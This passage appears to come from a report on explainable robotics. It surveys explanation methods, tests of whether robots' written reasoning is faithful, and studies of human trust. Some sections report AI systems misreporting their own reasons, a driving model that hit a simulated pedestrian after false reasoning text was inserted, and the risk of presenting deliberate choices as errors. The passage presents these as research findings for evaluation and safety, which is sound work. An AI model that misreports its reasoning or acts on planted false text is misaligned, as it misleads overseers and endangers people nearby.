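The templates give the figures behind the chosen action, but a teammate who asks why the robot did one thing instead of another also needs to know how the alternative would have turned out. *Explainable Planning*, a 2017 paper by Maria Fox, Derek Long and Daniele Magazzeni, proposed using the planner to find this out. The method works as follows for the supply robot that left the farm track.

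1. The software turns the medic's question into a constraint. "Why the wood?" becomes "the plan may not use the wood."
2. The planner runs again with the same map, costs and goal, plus the constraint.
3. The software compares the new plan with the original on time, risk and whether each reaches the goal.
4. The robot reports the differences that matter, for example "Any route that avoids the wood takes at least 30 minutes instead of 14."

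Forbidding the robot's choice produces its next-best plan, which may not be the one the medic has in mind. If she wants to know about the track, the constraint has to be "the plan must use the track." The planner may then find that the only way to use it is to wait 40 minutes for someone to move the tree. If it finds no plan, the robot has to tell her whether the planner proved that none exists or ran out of time searching.

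Both plans come from the planner and model that made the decision, so the comparison reflects the robot's actual priorities. However, it may not show how the robot reached its decision. Many planners stop at the first plan that is good enough, and such a planner may never have considered the track after detecting the tree. In that case, the comparison is a sound justification that the robot worked out afterwards. The comparison also repeats any error in the map. If the tree is really a shadow, both plans are wrong about the track, but naming the tree at least gives the medic something to check.

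Each alternative requires another planning run, which may take too long while the medic waits. Because the team had agreed on the track, the robot could compute the comparison with that route before it turns.

### Correcting the person's model

Sometimes the robot's plan looks wrong because the person's information is out of date. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the person's model of the task. The software needs its own model and an estimate of the person's. It looks for the smallest set of changes that would make the robot's plan the best one in the person's model.

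Suppose the medic believes that the track is clear and takes 10 minutes, that a stream makes the wood impassable, and that the road takes 30 minutes. The robot's model differs from hers in three ways: a tree blocks the track, the wood has no stream, and a new checkpoint adds five minutes to the road. The robot's best plan is to go through the wood, which takes 14 minutes.

The software first tries each correction alone. If it tells her only about the tree, the road becomes the best plan in her model, because she still believes there is a stream in the wood. If it tells her only about the missing stream or only about the checkpoint, the track remains best. It then tries pairs, and stops when the tree and the missing stream together make the wood the best plan in her model. The message is "A tree blocks the track, and the wood has no stream." It leaves out the checkpoint, which would not affect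 her judgment of the plan.

This gives a precise rule for what to leave out, but the search can be slow. The number of possible combinations grows from eight for three differences to more than a million for 20, and the planner may have to run again to test each one. The method also depends on estimating the person's beliefs correctly. If the software wrongly assumes that the medic knows the wood has no stream, it will leave that fact out and she will still think the plan is a mistake.

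The method also assumes that the robot's model is correct. If the robot has mistaken a shadow for a tree, the software will try to correct a medic who was right. Each correction should therefore include its source, such as "the front camera detected a tree", so that the medic can correct the robot instead.

### Separating the rewards

Some robots learn from experience to estimate the value of each action, which is the total reward they can expect after taking it. A single total doesn't show the trade-offs behind a choice. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, a 2019 paper by Zoe Juozapaitis, Anurag Koul and colleagues, proposes keeping a separate estimate for each type of reward. The robot adds up the estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

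The invented figures below compare the supply robot's detour through the wood with driving around the tree on soft ground. All are costs, so values closer to zero are better.

| Type of cost | Through the wood | Around the tree | Advantage of the wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | −14 | −11 | −3 |
| Damage to the blood | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Getting stuck | −2 | −15 | +13 |
| Being seen by the enemy | −1 | −4 | +3 |
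| Total | −21 | −31 | +10 |

The wood is worse by 6 units on time and damage. The lower risk of getting stuck is worth 13, enough to outweigh both, so the robot does not need to mention the enemy. It could report, "The wood is slower and rougher, but the ground beside the tree would probably trap the robot." A medic who knows that the ground has frozen hard can then overrule the robot.

If the robot chooses its actions by the sum of the components, this breakdown is exact and takes almost no extra time to produce. However, the designers have to separate the rewards before training, because a breakdown fitted to a finished controller is only an approximation. The estimates can also be wrong, and a component called "damage to the blood" is only as accurate as the designers' measure of damage.

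### Reading a behaviour tree

Many robots run on behaviour trees, which arrange a task as a hierarchy of checks and actions. The software runs through the tree many times a second. A sequence node runs its branches in order and fails as soon as one fails. A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds. The branches end in conditions, such as "is the track clear?", and actions, such as "drive along the track".

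The supply robot's behavior tree might have a fallback node with three branches, tried in order: drive along the track if it is clear, take a detour if it adds less than five minutes, or ask the medic what to do. At the fallen tree, the first check fails and the second succeeds, so the robot turns into the wood. A program can produce the explanation from the checks that ran: "Taking the detour because the track is blocked and the detour adds four minutes, under the five-minute limit." The program can also explain what an action is for by giving the goal above it in the behavior tree, or how the robot will do something by giving the steps below it.

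*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes three projects that build on this structure. Han and colleagues reorganised the tree into a goal, subgoals, steps and single actions, and filled in a template that depends on the question. Love and colleagues developed a method to answer contrastive why-questions with causes and counterfactuals, which are statements of what the robot would have done in other circumstances. LeMasurier and colleagues passed Han's structure to a language model, which wrote the explanation.

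An explanation read directly from the tree faithfully traces the decision to the condition that failed, but does not explain why that condition failed. For example, the result of "Is the track clear?" may come from a neural network that processes camera images, and the tree records only that result. The explanation therefore cannot tell the medic whether the tree in the camera image is really a shadow. The designer can partly address this by storing the image and the detection score with the result of the check.

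### Approximating a learned controller

A neural network that has learned to control a robot, called a policy, contains no rules that people can read. One option is to show people what it does. *HIGHLIGHTS*, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, picks out short clips of a policy's behaviour. It favours situations in which the best available action is worth much more than the worst, because a mistake there would have serious consequences. A military unit could watch such clips before a mission to learn how a robot handles blocked tracks. The clips show real behaviour but don't explain the reasons for it, and they may give people a poor idea of how the robot usually behaves.

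Another option is to train a simpler model to imitate the policy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, trained a decision tree to choose the same actions as the policy. To explain an action, their software finds the path through the tree that leads to it, turns the rules on that path into text, and has a language model rewrite the text as an explanation.

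The researchers tested this in simple simulated worlds, including a search-and-rescue task with a medic agent and an engineer agent. Hand-written rules controlled the agents, so the researchers knew the true reasons for their actions. The hardest cases were ambiguous. For example, an engineer moving east might be exploring or going to clear rubble. In 20 ambiguous cases where the agents were exploring first, explanations based on the decision path identified that strategy in 18. Without the decision path, a language model identified it in none, whether or not it received examples of the agent's behaviour. But even with the decision path, explanations were right about the agent's specific goal in only 7 of the 20 cases.

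An explanation drawn from a simpler model that imitates the robot's policy describes the simpler model, not the policy. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that this problem has no solution. If the simpler model matched the original completely, people could use this interpretable model instead and would have no black box to explain. They conclude that because it does not match, it is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts verify a system's outputs.

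This argument is right about the policy's reasons, but it is too strong because an imitation can be useful without sharing them. An engineer can measure how often the decision tree and the policy choose the same action, and a close imitation may help a teammate who only has to predict the robot's next move. In Zhang and colleagues' user study, participants who read the explanations predicted the agent's actions more accurately. High agreement still does not prove that the reasons match. If every fallen tree in the test data lay in shade, an imitation that reacts to shade would agree with a policy that reacts to fallen trees, but the two would disagree when the robot met a fallen tree in full sun.

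### Language models that narrate robot logs

A language model can also produce explanations from the robot's records, without any model of the policy. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, convert camera images, depth data, sound and the robot's internal state into a layered summary of what happened. They then ask a language model why the task failed, and a planner uses the answer to try again. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) presents RONAR, a later system that also uses planning information. On household tasks with a mobile robot, RONAR explained failures about 11 per cent better than REFLECT. People who read its narration found failures about as accurately as people who watched raw video, but much faster. People given all the raw sensor data were no more accurate than those given video. RONAR was slow enough to affect its use on real robots.

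These systems mostly explain what went wrong. They may correctly describe how a robot dropped a cup without establishing why the controller chose that grip. If the log doesn't record the controller's reasons, the language model has to infer them, and a fluent guess looks the same as a recorded fact. Zhang and colleagues found that laypeople had trouble spotting false details in such explanations.

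It is safer to work out an explanation's content by other means and use the language model only for the wording. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tested this with a laboratory version of an industrial task in which a person and a robot inspect computer drive cases. Their software records the cost, duration and number of steps of each run. For each property, it finds the shortest range of values that contains a chosen share of past runs, and marks any value outside that range as atypical. A run is typical only if all its properties are. The software then compares two runs using an ontology, a set of formal definitions and logical rules, and a language model rewrites the result. This could help people who know a robot well understand why it is behaving differently than usual.

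The rewritten explanations were shorter and easier to read, and automatic scores indicated that they kept the original meaning. These scores are a weak check for safety because sentences with opposite meanings, such as "the track is clear" and "the track is not clear", can differ by only one word. A program should also compare every number, name and negation in the final sentence with the record.

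Language models also misreport their own reasons. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed one piece of information in a question at a time and measured the effect on the answer. They then compared the information that affected the answer with what the model's explanation presented as important. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the model. The same test works on robots, although the study did not involve them.

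### Robots that write out their reasoning

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Some of these models write a short passage of reasoning before each movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) points out that writing this passage may improve the robot's performance even if the passage is unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe how the robot chose its action. An unfaithful passage can still look like an ideal explanation because it is in plain language and the robot produces it before acting.

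Researchers test faithfulness by checking whether the text agrees with the movement, or by changing the text to see whether the movement changes to match. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did both with driving models in a simulator, and the results conflicted. The stated intentions of a model called ORION matched its driving in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation. Replacing its reasoning with a passage that had earlier led it to brake shortened its planned path in 81.9 per cent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. However, shuffling the words of that passage into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4 per cent and 0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. ORION's text and movements agreed because both responded to the same images, not because the text guided the movements.

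Alpamayo 1.5, a model from the chip maker Nvidia, showed the opposite pattern. Its text matched its driving less often, partly because the car slowed early and the model kept producing instructions to brake after the car had almost stopped. But when the researchers inserted text describing a car ahead while the road was empty, the simulated vehicle travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text by the same method, and the driving did not change. The measured effects are probably an upper bound, because Alpamayo was trained on real roads and the simulator's images differed from its training data.

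The comparison shows that a match between a car's written reasoning and its movement is poor evidence that the reasoning reflects how the car made its decision. An observer who watched both cars and read their reasoning would have trusted the wrong car.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between Alpamayo 1.5 and DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. Across 1,509 simulated episodes, DeepThinkVLA's text very often stated an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper then moved in the stated direction 9.0 per cent of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9 per cent of the time, and did not noticeably move in the other 76.1 per cent. Some of the cases without movement may not be errors, since the text may mention a grasp while the arm is still approaching the object. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. When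 the text stated an intention to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

Karnik and colleagues also replaced the arm's reasoning text in 100 episodes. The arm succeeded in 86 per cent of them with its own text, 89 per cent with correct text, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no text. The differences were not statistically significant, although a test of this size could miss an effect of up to about 10 percentage points.

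DeepThinkVLA does use its reasoning text in some conditions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave it instructions that named the wrong objects, and supplying correct reasoning text recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. Their tasks all took place in one scene with ten possible goals, so the arm could identify its goal only from words. In Karnik and colleagues' test, the arm could probably get the goal from the instruction, which was correct. A model's faithfulness score on one task may therefore not carry over to another, so faithfulness has to be tested in the conditions in which people will rely on the text.

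Asking a model questions about what it sees cannot replace these tests. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, 2026) compared ten driving models and found no correlation between how well they answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurately they predicted a path.

### Training robots to act on their stated reasons

Developers can strengthen the link between text and movement. The training data for *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an earlier version of the same driving model, tie each passage of reasoning to one driving decision. Each passage includes only the factors that motivated the decision and leaves out causes that appeared after it. Version 1.5 had further training to make its movements match its text, along with more data and a stronger underlying model. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the text affected the earlier version's movements only a third to a fifth as much as version 1.5's.

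Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model with a second network that checks five links: from the image to the description of the scene, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the chosen manoeuvre, from the manoeuvre to the path, and from the justification to the path. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61.4 per cent of cases, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model trained only for path accuracy, but the path error was about 4 per cent larger.

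Foutter and colleagues state that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because a network can write an explanation consistent with its path and still have chosen that path for other reasons. They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in 7.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. Both results are very low, and the difference of about two scenes is too small to show that one model is better.

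Another approach makes the robot follow its written plan. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes the gap between a robot's plan and the outcome of its movements. Its method generates several possible movements and selects one whose outcome fits the plan. The plan then constrains the action, regardless of the network's original reasons.

A model that acts on its text can also act on false text. Nguyen and colleagues inserted "road is clear" into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning when a pedestrian was standing near the kerb, and the simulated car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. Without the insertion, it always stopped. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. Karnik and colleagues used the link between text and action to improve safety. Their monitor detects reasoning that is likely to be wrong and steers the model towards better text. In 300 difficult driving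 clips, this cut Alpamayo 1.5's collision rate from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. With the robot arm, the monitor made the text much more accurate but didn't change the success rate.

Generating all this text takes time. The monitor added about 81 per cent to Alpamayo 1.5's computing time and brought each step to about 2.3 seconds on a data-centre processor. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 30 metres in that time. *Fast ECoT* (2025) speeds up a robot arm's reasoning by reusing earlier text. It measures faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short after each step, forcing the robot to act, and recording how far the action differs from the one it would take after all the steps. A version that writes and acts at the same time was generally less faithful, probably because the text lagged behind the movements.

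### Choosing a method

The choice of explanation method depends mainly on how the robot makes decisions. Computing time matters more for a medic, who has seconds, than for an investigator, who has weeks.

| Method | Faithfulness | Computing time | Robots it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from a POMDP | Reports figures from the robot's own model, including its errors | Very little beyond the decision itself | Robots that plan with explicit probabilities and rewards |
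| Contrastive replanning | High, though the robot may not have considered the alternative at the time | At least one more planning run per question | Robots whose planner accepts extra constraints |
| Model reconciliation | True to the robot's model, but depends on a guess about the person's | Potentially very long, as the number of differences grows | Planning robots with small models and a shared plan |
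| Reward decomposition | Exact if the robot chooses by the sum of the components | Very little, but designers must prepare for it before training | Robots that estimate the value of each action |
| Behaviour-tree explanation | Exact down to the last check, with no reason for its result | Very little | Robots that run on behaviour trees |
| Policy summary | Real behaviour without reasons | Done before deployment | Learned controllers that engineers can run repeatedly and that estimate the value of actions |
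| Imitation by a decision tree | Approximate, and hard to verify | Long preparation, then one language-model query per explanation | Any controller whose actions engineers can sample |
| Narration of logs | Depends on whether the log contains reasons | Often slow | Any robot that keeps detailed logs |
| Written reasoning | Varies by model and task | Adds to every decision | Vision-language-action models |

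Most field and hospital robots will need more than one of these methods. The supply robot might use a neural network to detect the tree, a planner to choose the wood, and a behaviour tree to decide whether to ask the medic. Its explanation can combine the detection score, the planner's comparison and the five-minute limit, all of which the robot has on record. The explanation of the detection will be the weakest part, so the robot should include the image if the medic has time to look at it.

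If a supplier's robot gives written reasoning, the buyer should ask for results from tests that change that text. The supplier should run the tests on the tasks the robot will actually do, replacing the stated reason with a false one, with shuffled words, and with no text, and report how the robot's movements change each time. If the robot performs as well with shuffled words as with the original text, the text may still help engineers find faults, but teammates should not receive it as the reason for what the robot did.

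## Choosing when to explain, how much and in what form

An explanation can be correct and faithful but still arrive too late, or take attention that the medic needs for the casualty. A designer can estimate how long an explanation takes to say. In the stretcher robot example, the sentence for the medic has about 28 words. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking rate, it lasts 11 seconds, and a robot moving at walking pace covers about 15 metres in that time. If the robot starts speaking as it turns, the medic will be well along the wall before she hears that the end of the track is unscanned. "Turning left, ditch too steep" takes two seconds, and the robot can say the rest while they walk.

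### Before, during or after the action

An explanation must come before a robot's action to give a teammate the chance to prevent it. *Describe-Then-Act* (2026) points out that most methods for interpreting the behaviour of AI agents still analyse failures afterwards, which is too late when a robot's action cannot be undone. For example, if a turn has already tipped a stretcher over, learning the reason for the turn does little to help the medic.

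LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, compared warnings before a failure with explanations after it. They added nodes called assumption checkers to a robot's behaviour tree. Each node tests an assumption, such as that the robot's camera is still sending new images or that a bin of screws is where the vision system located it. If an assumption no longer holds, the robot can report the problem before it attempts the action.

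The researchers showed 186 people recruited online videos of a real one-armed mobile robot. The robot had to put a screw in a tray of gearbox parts while an experimenter emptied the screw bin, moved it, or put the tray out of reach. In one version, the robot reported only that it could not complete its task. In another, it failed first and then reported why, for example that it could not pick up the screw because it could not detect it. In the third, it named the broken assumption and the step it would be unable to do as a result. People rated the robot in the third version as more intelligent and trustworthy, and its explanations as clearer and better timed.

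The warning differed from the later explanation in content as well as timing. A worker who hears that the robot could not detect a screw doesn't know whether to refill the bin or move it back, whereas the warning identified the cause. The higher ratings may therefore be due as much to knowing the cause as to hearing it earlier. The participants only watched, so the study doesn't show whether warnings helped people assist the robot faster.

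Every video showed a real problem, so the study could not measure the harm done by false warnings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot would fail at 20 of every 1,000 tasks. Its checkers catch 18 of those failures but also raise a warning in 5 per cent of the 980 tasks that would have gone well. That makes 49 false warnings and 18 true ones, so almost three-quarters of the warnings are false. A busy teammate would soon ignore them. The robot can avoid some false warnings by checking again before it speaks, and the designer can limit early warnings to actions that are dangerous or hard to undo.

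Explaining during the action suits decisions that cannot wait for a discussion, and it lets the robot split a long message into parts. *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction* cites earlier work that recommends giving complex explanations as the task proceeds. The medic could hear about the ditch at the turn and about the unscanned ground a minute later, while she still has time to send someone ahead.

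A robot should explain afterwards when explaining first would delay a protective action. For example, a robot that detects a person stepping in front of it should brake before it explains. It should also explain later when its teammate is too busy to listen and the reason can wait. The drawback is that the teammate has to act on her own guess until the robot explains.

### A detour with and without a reason

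The supply robot's turn into the wood closely resembles an experiment in *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024). On a desktop computer, 82 people, mostly university students, each carried out a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. The team had to reach a drop zone in time for a helicopter to deliver supplies. The robot had to find the fastest safe route and provide cover, while the participant had to stay close to it and count red and blue barrels that might be explosive devices. The researchers had scripted the robot's path and all its messages.

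Everyone first watched a video of the planned route and was told to follow it strictly because the team had coordinated it with the helicopter pilot. They then completed a training mission in which the robot kept to the plan and crossed a river by a bridge. In the main mission, the robot left the route and headed for the riverbed, which was not yet in view. Half the participants heard nothing, while the rest heard, "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." The second group also heard routine updates in both missions, such as that the robot was approaching the bridge.

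At the riverbed, about half of each group read on the screen that they had crossed and arrived two minutes early. The others read that the riverbed had not fully dried up, quicksand had blocked the way, and the mission had failed.

Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity, the three grounds for trust that Mayer and colleagues identified, at four points in the mission. Just after the turn, people who had heard the reason rated the robot an average of 1.2 points higher on a 7-point scale than people who had not. The gap was 1.0 shortly before the outcome and 0.8 after it. Trust stayed stable through the turn in the group that heard the explanation and fell in the other group. The explanation raised ratings of ability and integrity but not of benevolence. The groups did not differ significantly in reported workload or in accuracy at counting barrels.

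The outcome also had a large effect. People whose detour had succeeded then rated the robot 1.6 points higher than people whose detour had failed. Kox and colleagues had expected a failure to do less damage if the robot had explained the detour, but the gap between the explaining and the silent robot did not depend significantly on whether the detour succeeded. With groups of about 20 people, the study could have missed a modest difference. By the end, the robot that had explained its detour and failed was not rated significantly differently from the robot that had stayed silent and succeeded.

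An explanation can therefore protect trust in a poor choice as well as in a good one. In the failed missions, the reason participants heard was partly wrong, because the river had not fully dried up. The robot made the same mistake with or without an explanation, but people trusted it more when it explained the detour. Some of the extra trust may be deserved, because a robot that reports a change of plan is a better teammate than one that doesn't. But the higher ratings are not evidence that people judged the detour correctly. A message that also gave the evidence and its limits, such as "riverbed looks dry on camera; surface not tested", would have given participants a reason for doubt.

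Participants had to follow the robot, so the study measured what they thought of it, not whether they would choose to rely on it. Only the explaining robot spoke, and its voice alone might have raised trust, but routine updates in the same voice had no effect on trust during the training mission, when everything went to plan. Kox and colleagues suggest this was because participants already knew what to expect from the video. This is a good reason to put as much as possible into the briefing and save live messages for events that depart from it.

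### When the robot declines a request

An explanation took longer to help when the robot refused a teammate's request. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game for about 20 minutes, 14 in person and 24 online. They searched a building and put out fires, some of which needed the robot's help. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with one of these fires because it was leading a bystander out of the building, out of the player's sight. It came back 30 seconds later. Half the players read the message "I'm busy," and the other half read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate.

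Players rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game. After the refusal, the average fell from 8.11 to 4.26 among those who read "I'm busy" and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who read the reason. By the end, it had recovered to 6.21 without the reason and to 7.89 with it, a statistically significant difference.

A longer trust questionnaire, which players took before and after the game, gives weaker support. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 points with it. The two falls are almost the same size, so this measure does not show that the explanation made a difference. Webb and colleagues still take it as a further sign that the explanation helped, because only the first fall was statistically significant.

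Kox and colleagues' robot kept trust stable by explaining its detour, but trust in Webb and colleagues' robot fell by more than three points even though it gave a good reason. The type of event probably matters, since the first robot was still heading for the team's goal while the second left the player alone with a fire. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a rejection first and weigh the reason for it later. Trust in their robot later recovered, but the robot had also resumed helping after 30 seconds, so the reason alone might not have restored any trust.

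The player couldn't tell from either message how long the robot would be away, and a person needs to know that to decide whether to wait. A seven-word message, "Evacuating a bystander, back in 30 seconds", would give both the time and the reason. It might not soften the player's first reaction, but it would help them act sensibly despite it.

### Repairing trust after a failure

When a failure is the robot's fault, the robot can apologise as well as explain. In experiments for Kox's dissertation, after an AI agent gave civilians wrong advice, their trust recovered if its apology included "I am sorry", and recovered more if it also explained the error. Expressing regret did not have this effect on soldiers. Some told the researchers afterwards that "I was wrong" is acceptable in the Dutch military, but that people there very rarely say they are sorry.

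Before any error had occurred, both groups trusted advice more when it came with a certainty figure, such as "danger detected with 80% certainty". Among civilians, the figure also reduced the loss of trust after an error. For a military team, a plain account of the error and a realistic estimate the next time are therefore better than an expression of regret.

Another experiment in the dissertation, with 44 mostly Dutch students, compared two explanations an agent gave for leading a person into a hazard. When the agent called it an error, ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered. When it called it a deliberate choice to put the team's goal above the person's safety, only the ability rating recovered, while the integrity rating levelled off and the benevolence rating fell further.

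The fall in perceived benevolence was reasonable, because the person had learned that the agent would accept a risk to them. This result shows a danger of designing explanations to maximise trust, which would give developers a motive to make robots describe deliberate choices as mistakes. Kox argues that an agent should communicate its priorities before the mission. She expects this to make such choices less damaging to trust, but had not tested it.

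The timing of an apology also affects whether it works. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner tested 319 people in a virtual office evacuation. After the robot made a mistake, apologies, promises and extra reasons to trust it could all restore trust if the robot gave them when it next asked people to follow it, but not if it gave them immediately after the mistake. This favours giving the explanation when the person has to decide whether to rely on the robot again. A persuasive message is also more dangerous at that point, because the person may follow a robot whose fault nobody has fixed. The robot should therefore say what has changed since the failure, or that nothing has.

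### How much detail a teammate can use

When a robot stops and needs help, there is a practical test of how much detail to include, which is whether the person can find the fault and fix it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, ran this test with 70 non-experts online. Participants saw a simulated robot fail to move objects in a kitchen and had to identify the cause and the solution. The robot gave either no explanation or one of four types:

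- The failed action: "Robot could not find the object."
- The failed action and its cause, for example that something was hiding the object.
- The failed action and the last successful one, for example that the robot had finished scanning but could not find the object.
- The failed action, its cause and the last successful action.

People identified faults significantly better with explanations that included the cause than with explanations that left it out or with no explanation. Knowing the last successful action also helped, compared with no explanation. Explanations with all three pieces of information did best overall and were especially useful for faults inside the robot, such as a software error, which leave no visible sign in the room. The evidence that explanations helped people choose the right solution was weaker, although people who received the cause or the recent history improved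 more than people who received nothing.

The most useful type of explanation was also the longest. Das and colleagues' example has 24 words and would take almost 10 seconds to say. "Scan complete, object hidden from view" gives the same facts in six words. To shorten an explanation, a designer should remove repetition and words needed only for grammar before removing the cause.

Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write these explanations. Across ten trained versions, it produced the correct one for an average of 82 per cent of failures in an office not included in its training data. In a second study of 41 people, those given the network's explanations did about as well as those given scripted ones. The test favoured the network, because the researchers used the best of the ten versions, chosen by its performance on the same office scenes. The groups of 12 to 15 people were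 also too small to rule out a real difference.

Wrong explanations matter because people may act on them with confidence. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier paper on this work, found that explanations made people more confident and the task seem easier. The network sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others. A confident helper who was given the wrong cause would move the object the wrong way.

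Explaining a robot's decisions does not always make it seem more competent. In an online study, *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people videos of two simulated robots playing a complex version of noughts and crosses. One robot explained its moves and the other only announced them. The explanations made the robot seem more lively and human-like, but not more competent or intelligent.

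The researchers take this as a sign that explanations were not enough to raise perceived competence. Participants were also right not to rate the explaining robot as more competent, because both robots used the same algorithm and were equally good at the game. The explanations came from 12 hand-written rules that justified each move after the algorithm had chosen it, so they would have been a poor reason to trust the robot more.

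### Workload and complacency

More detailed explanations can increase a teammate's workload, the share of her mental capacity that a task takes up. They can also make her complacent, so that she accepts the machine's output without checking it. Much of the evidence on both comes from simulations in which one operator supervises several vehicles with the help of a planning agent.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, is one of the most encouraging of these studies because people made better decisions as a software agent's displays became more detailed, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. Participants directed a mix of uncrewed vehicles, and the agent recommended two plans for each mission. Its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because the operator had information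 it lacked, such as the commander's intent. Each participant used three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added its projected outcomes and uncertainty.

Julia Wright and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017). Participants guided a convoy of three simulated vehicles while watching for threats and keeping in contact with their command. A route-planning agent suggested changes to the route, and about a third of its suggestions were wrong. One group received only the suggestions, another also received the reasons for them, and a third received the reasons and the age of the agent's information. The reasons made people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, but complacency increased again in the third group. The researchers concluded that the extra information was ambiguous and that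 people responded by deferring to the agent.

Knowing the age of a threat report is sometimes useful, but an operator who reads that a report is four hours old still has to work out whether the threat has moved on. If she has no time or means to do so, the age gives her another problem to solve without helping her decide. The agent should also tell her what the age means for her decision, such as "threat report four hours old; treat the north road as unchecked."

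The two experiments are compatible because the value of extra detail depends on whether the operator can use it. In Mercado's task, people could compare the agent's reasoning with information they already had. Wright's participants knew little about their surroundings, and the last detail added did not help them judge the route.

Other research suggests that the effect depends on the task. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* concluded in 2022 that transparency is a promising way to improve performance without adding workload when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions*, a 2021 experimental paper, argues that transparency can lower workload by sparing people from guessing why something unusual happened. Transparency can also raise workload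 if descriptions are too long or the display changes in complicated ways.

Most of this evidence comes from people at screens, using displays built for the task. A medic on foot has to watch the ground, the casualty and the robot, often with both hands full. Kox and colleagues found no increase in workload, but their participants heard only four short messages in the main mission. This result supports brief spoken explanations for people on the move, but it doesn't show how a medic would cope with the detailed displays in Mercado's study.

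### Speech, text or display

The best form for an explanation depends on which of the teammate's senses are free, whether she needs the information again later, and who else is nearby.

| Form | What speaks for it under time pressure | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | She can keep her eyes and hands on the task | Noise can cover it, and bystanders can hear it |
| Text | She can read it when she is free and check a number twice | She has to look away from the task |
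| Map or image | It shows a place or a new route faster than words | It needs a screen or a surface, and may not give the reason |
| Light, tone or gesture | She can recognise it in under a second | It can carry only a few meanings, which she has to learn beforehand |

*Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024) compared some of these forms in person with 24 people. A robot failed to pick up or place blocks and then explained the failure. The failures included objects that were out of reach or the wrong size. Ngo's master's thesis (2024) lists the four combinations the robot used to explain them: head movements alone, or head movements with one of three additions: arm movements, a projected image or speech. Participants preferred speech because it was more like human communication. Projected images had about the same effect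 as the other forms without speech.

In an emergency, some qualities matter more than similarity to humans. The result shows that people find speech natural, but not that it helps them act faster or more accurately. Speech leaves a medic's eyes and hands free, which is a strong practical advantage, but only if she can hear it.

Noise in intensive care units regularly exceeds safe limits and can drown out important alarms, according to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, which covers patient monitors and not robots. Displays that show dozens of values for several patients at once split the attention of staff. A robot that adds another voice and another screen could make both problems worse. It would be better if the robot showed the reason for its decision on a display the nurse already uses, and spoke only when she must act immediately.

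Two forms can also work together. *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures* (Pramanick, Rossi and colleagues) cites earlier research suggesting that using several channels makes explanations clearer. But the channels have to agree. If the robot says that the track is blocked but the map still shows the old route, the medic has to work out which is out of date. The software should produce the speech and the display from the same stored decision and update both at the same time.

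The supply robot could sensibly combine a short spoken message at the turn with a map showing the new route and the reason for the change. The medic hears what she needs right away and can look at the map when the terrain allows.

### Fixed or adapted to the person

A fixed format works well under time pressure because people learn it. If every message gives the action, then the reason, then the delay, a medic knows when she has heard enough. The robot also doesn't need to estimate her state of mind. An adapted format can leave out what a particular person doesn't need, but the robot may misjudge that person, and a format that keeps changing is harder to follow.

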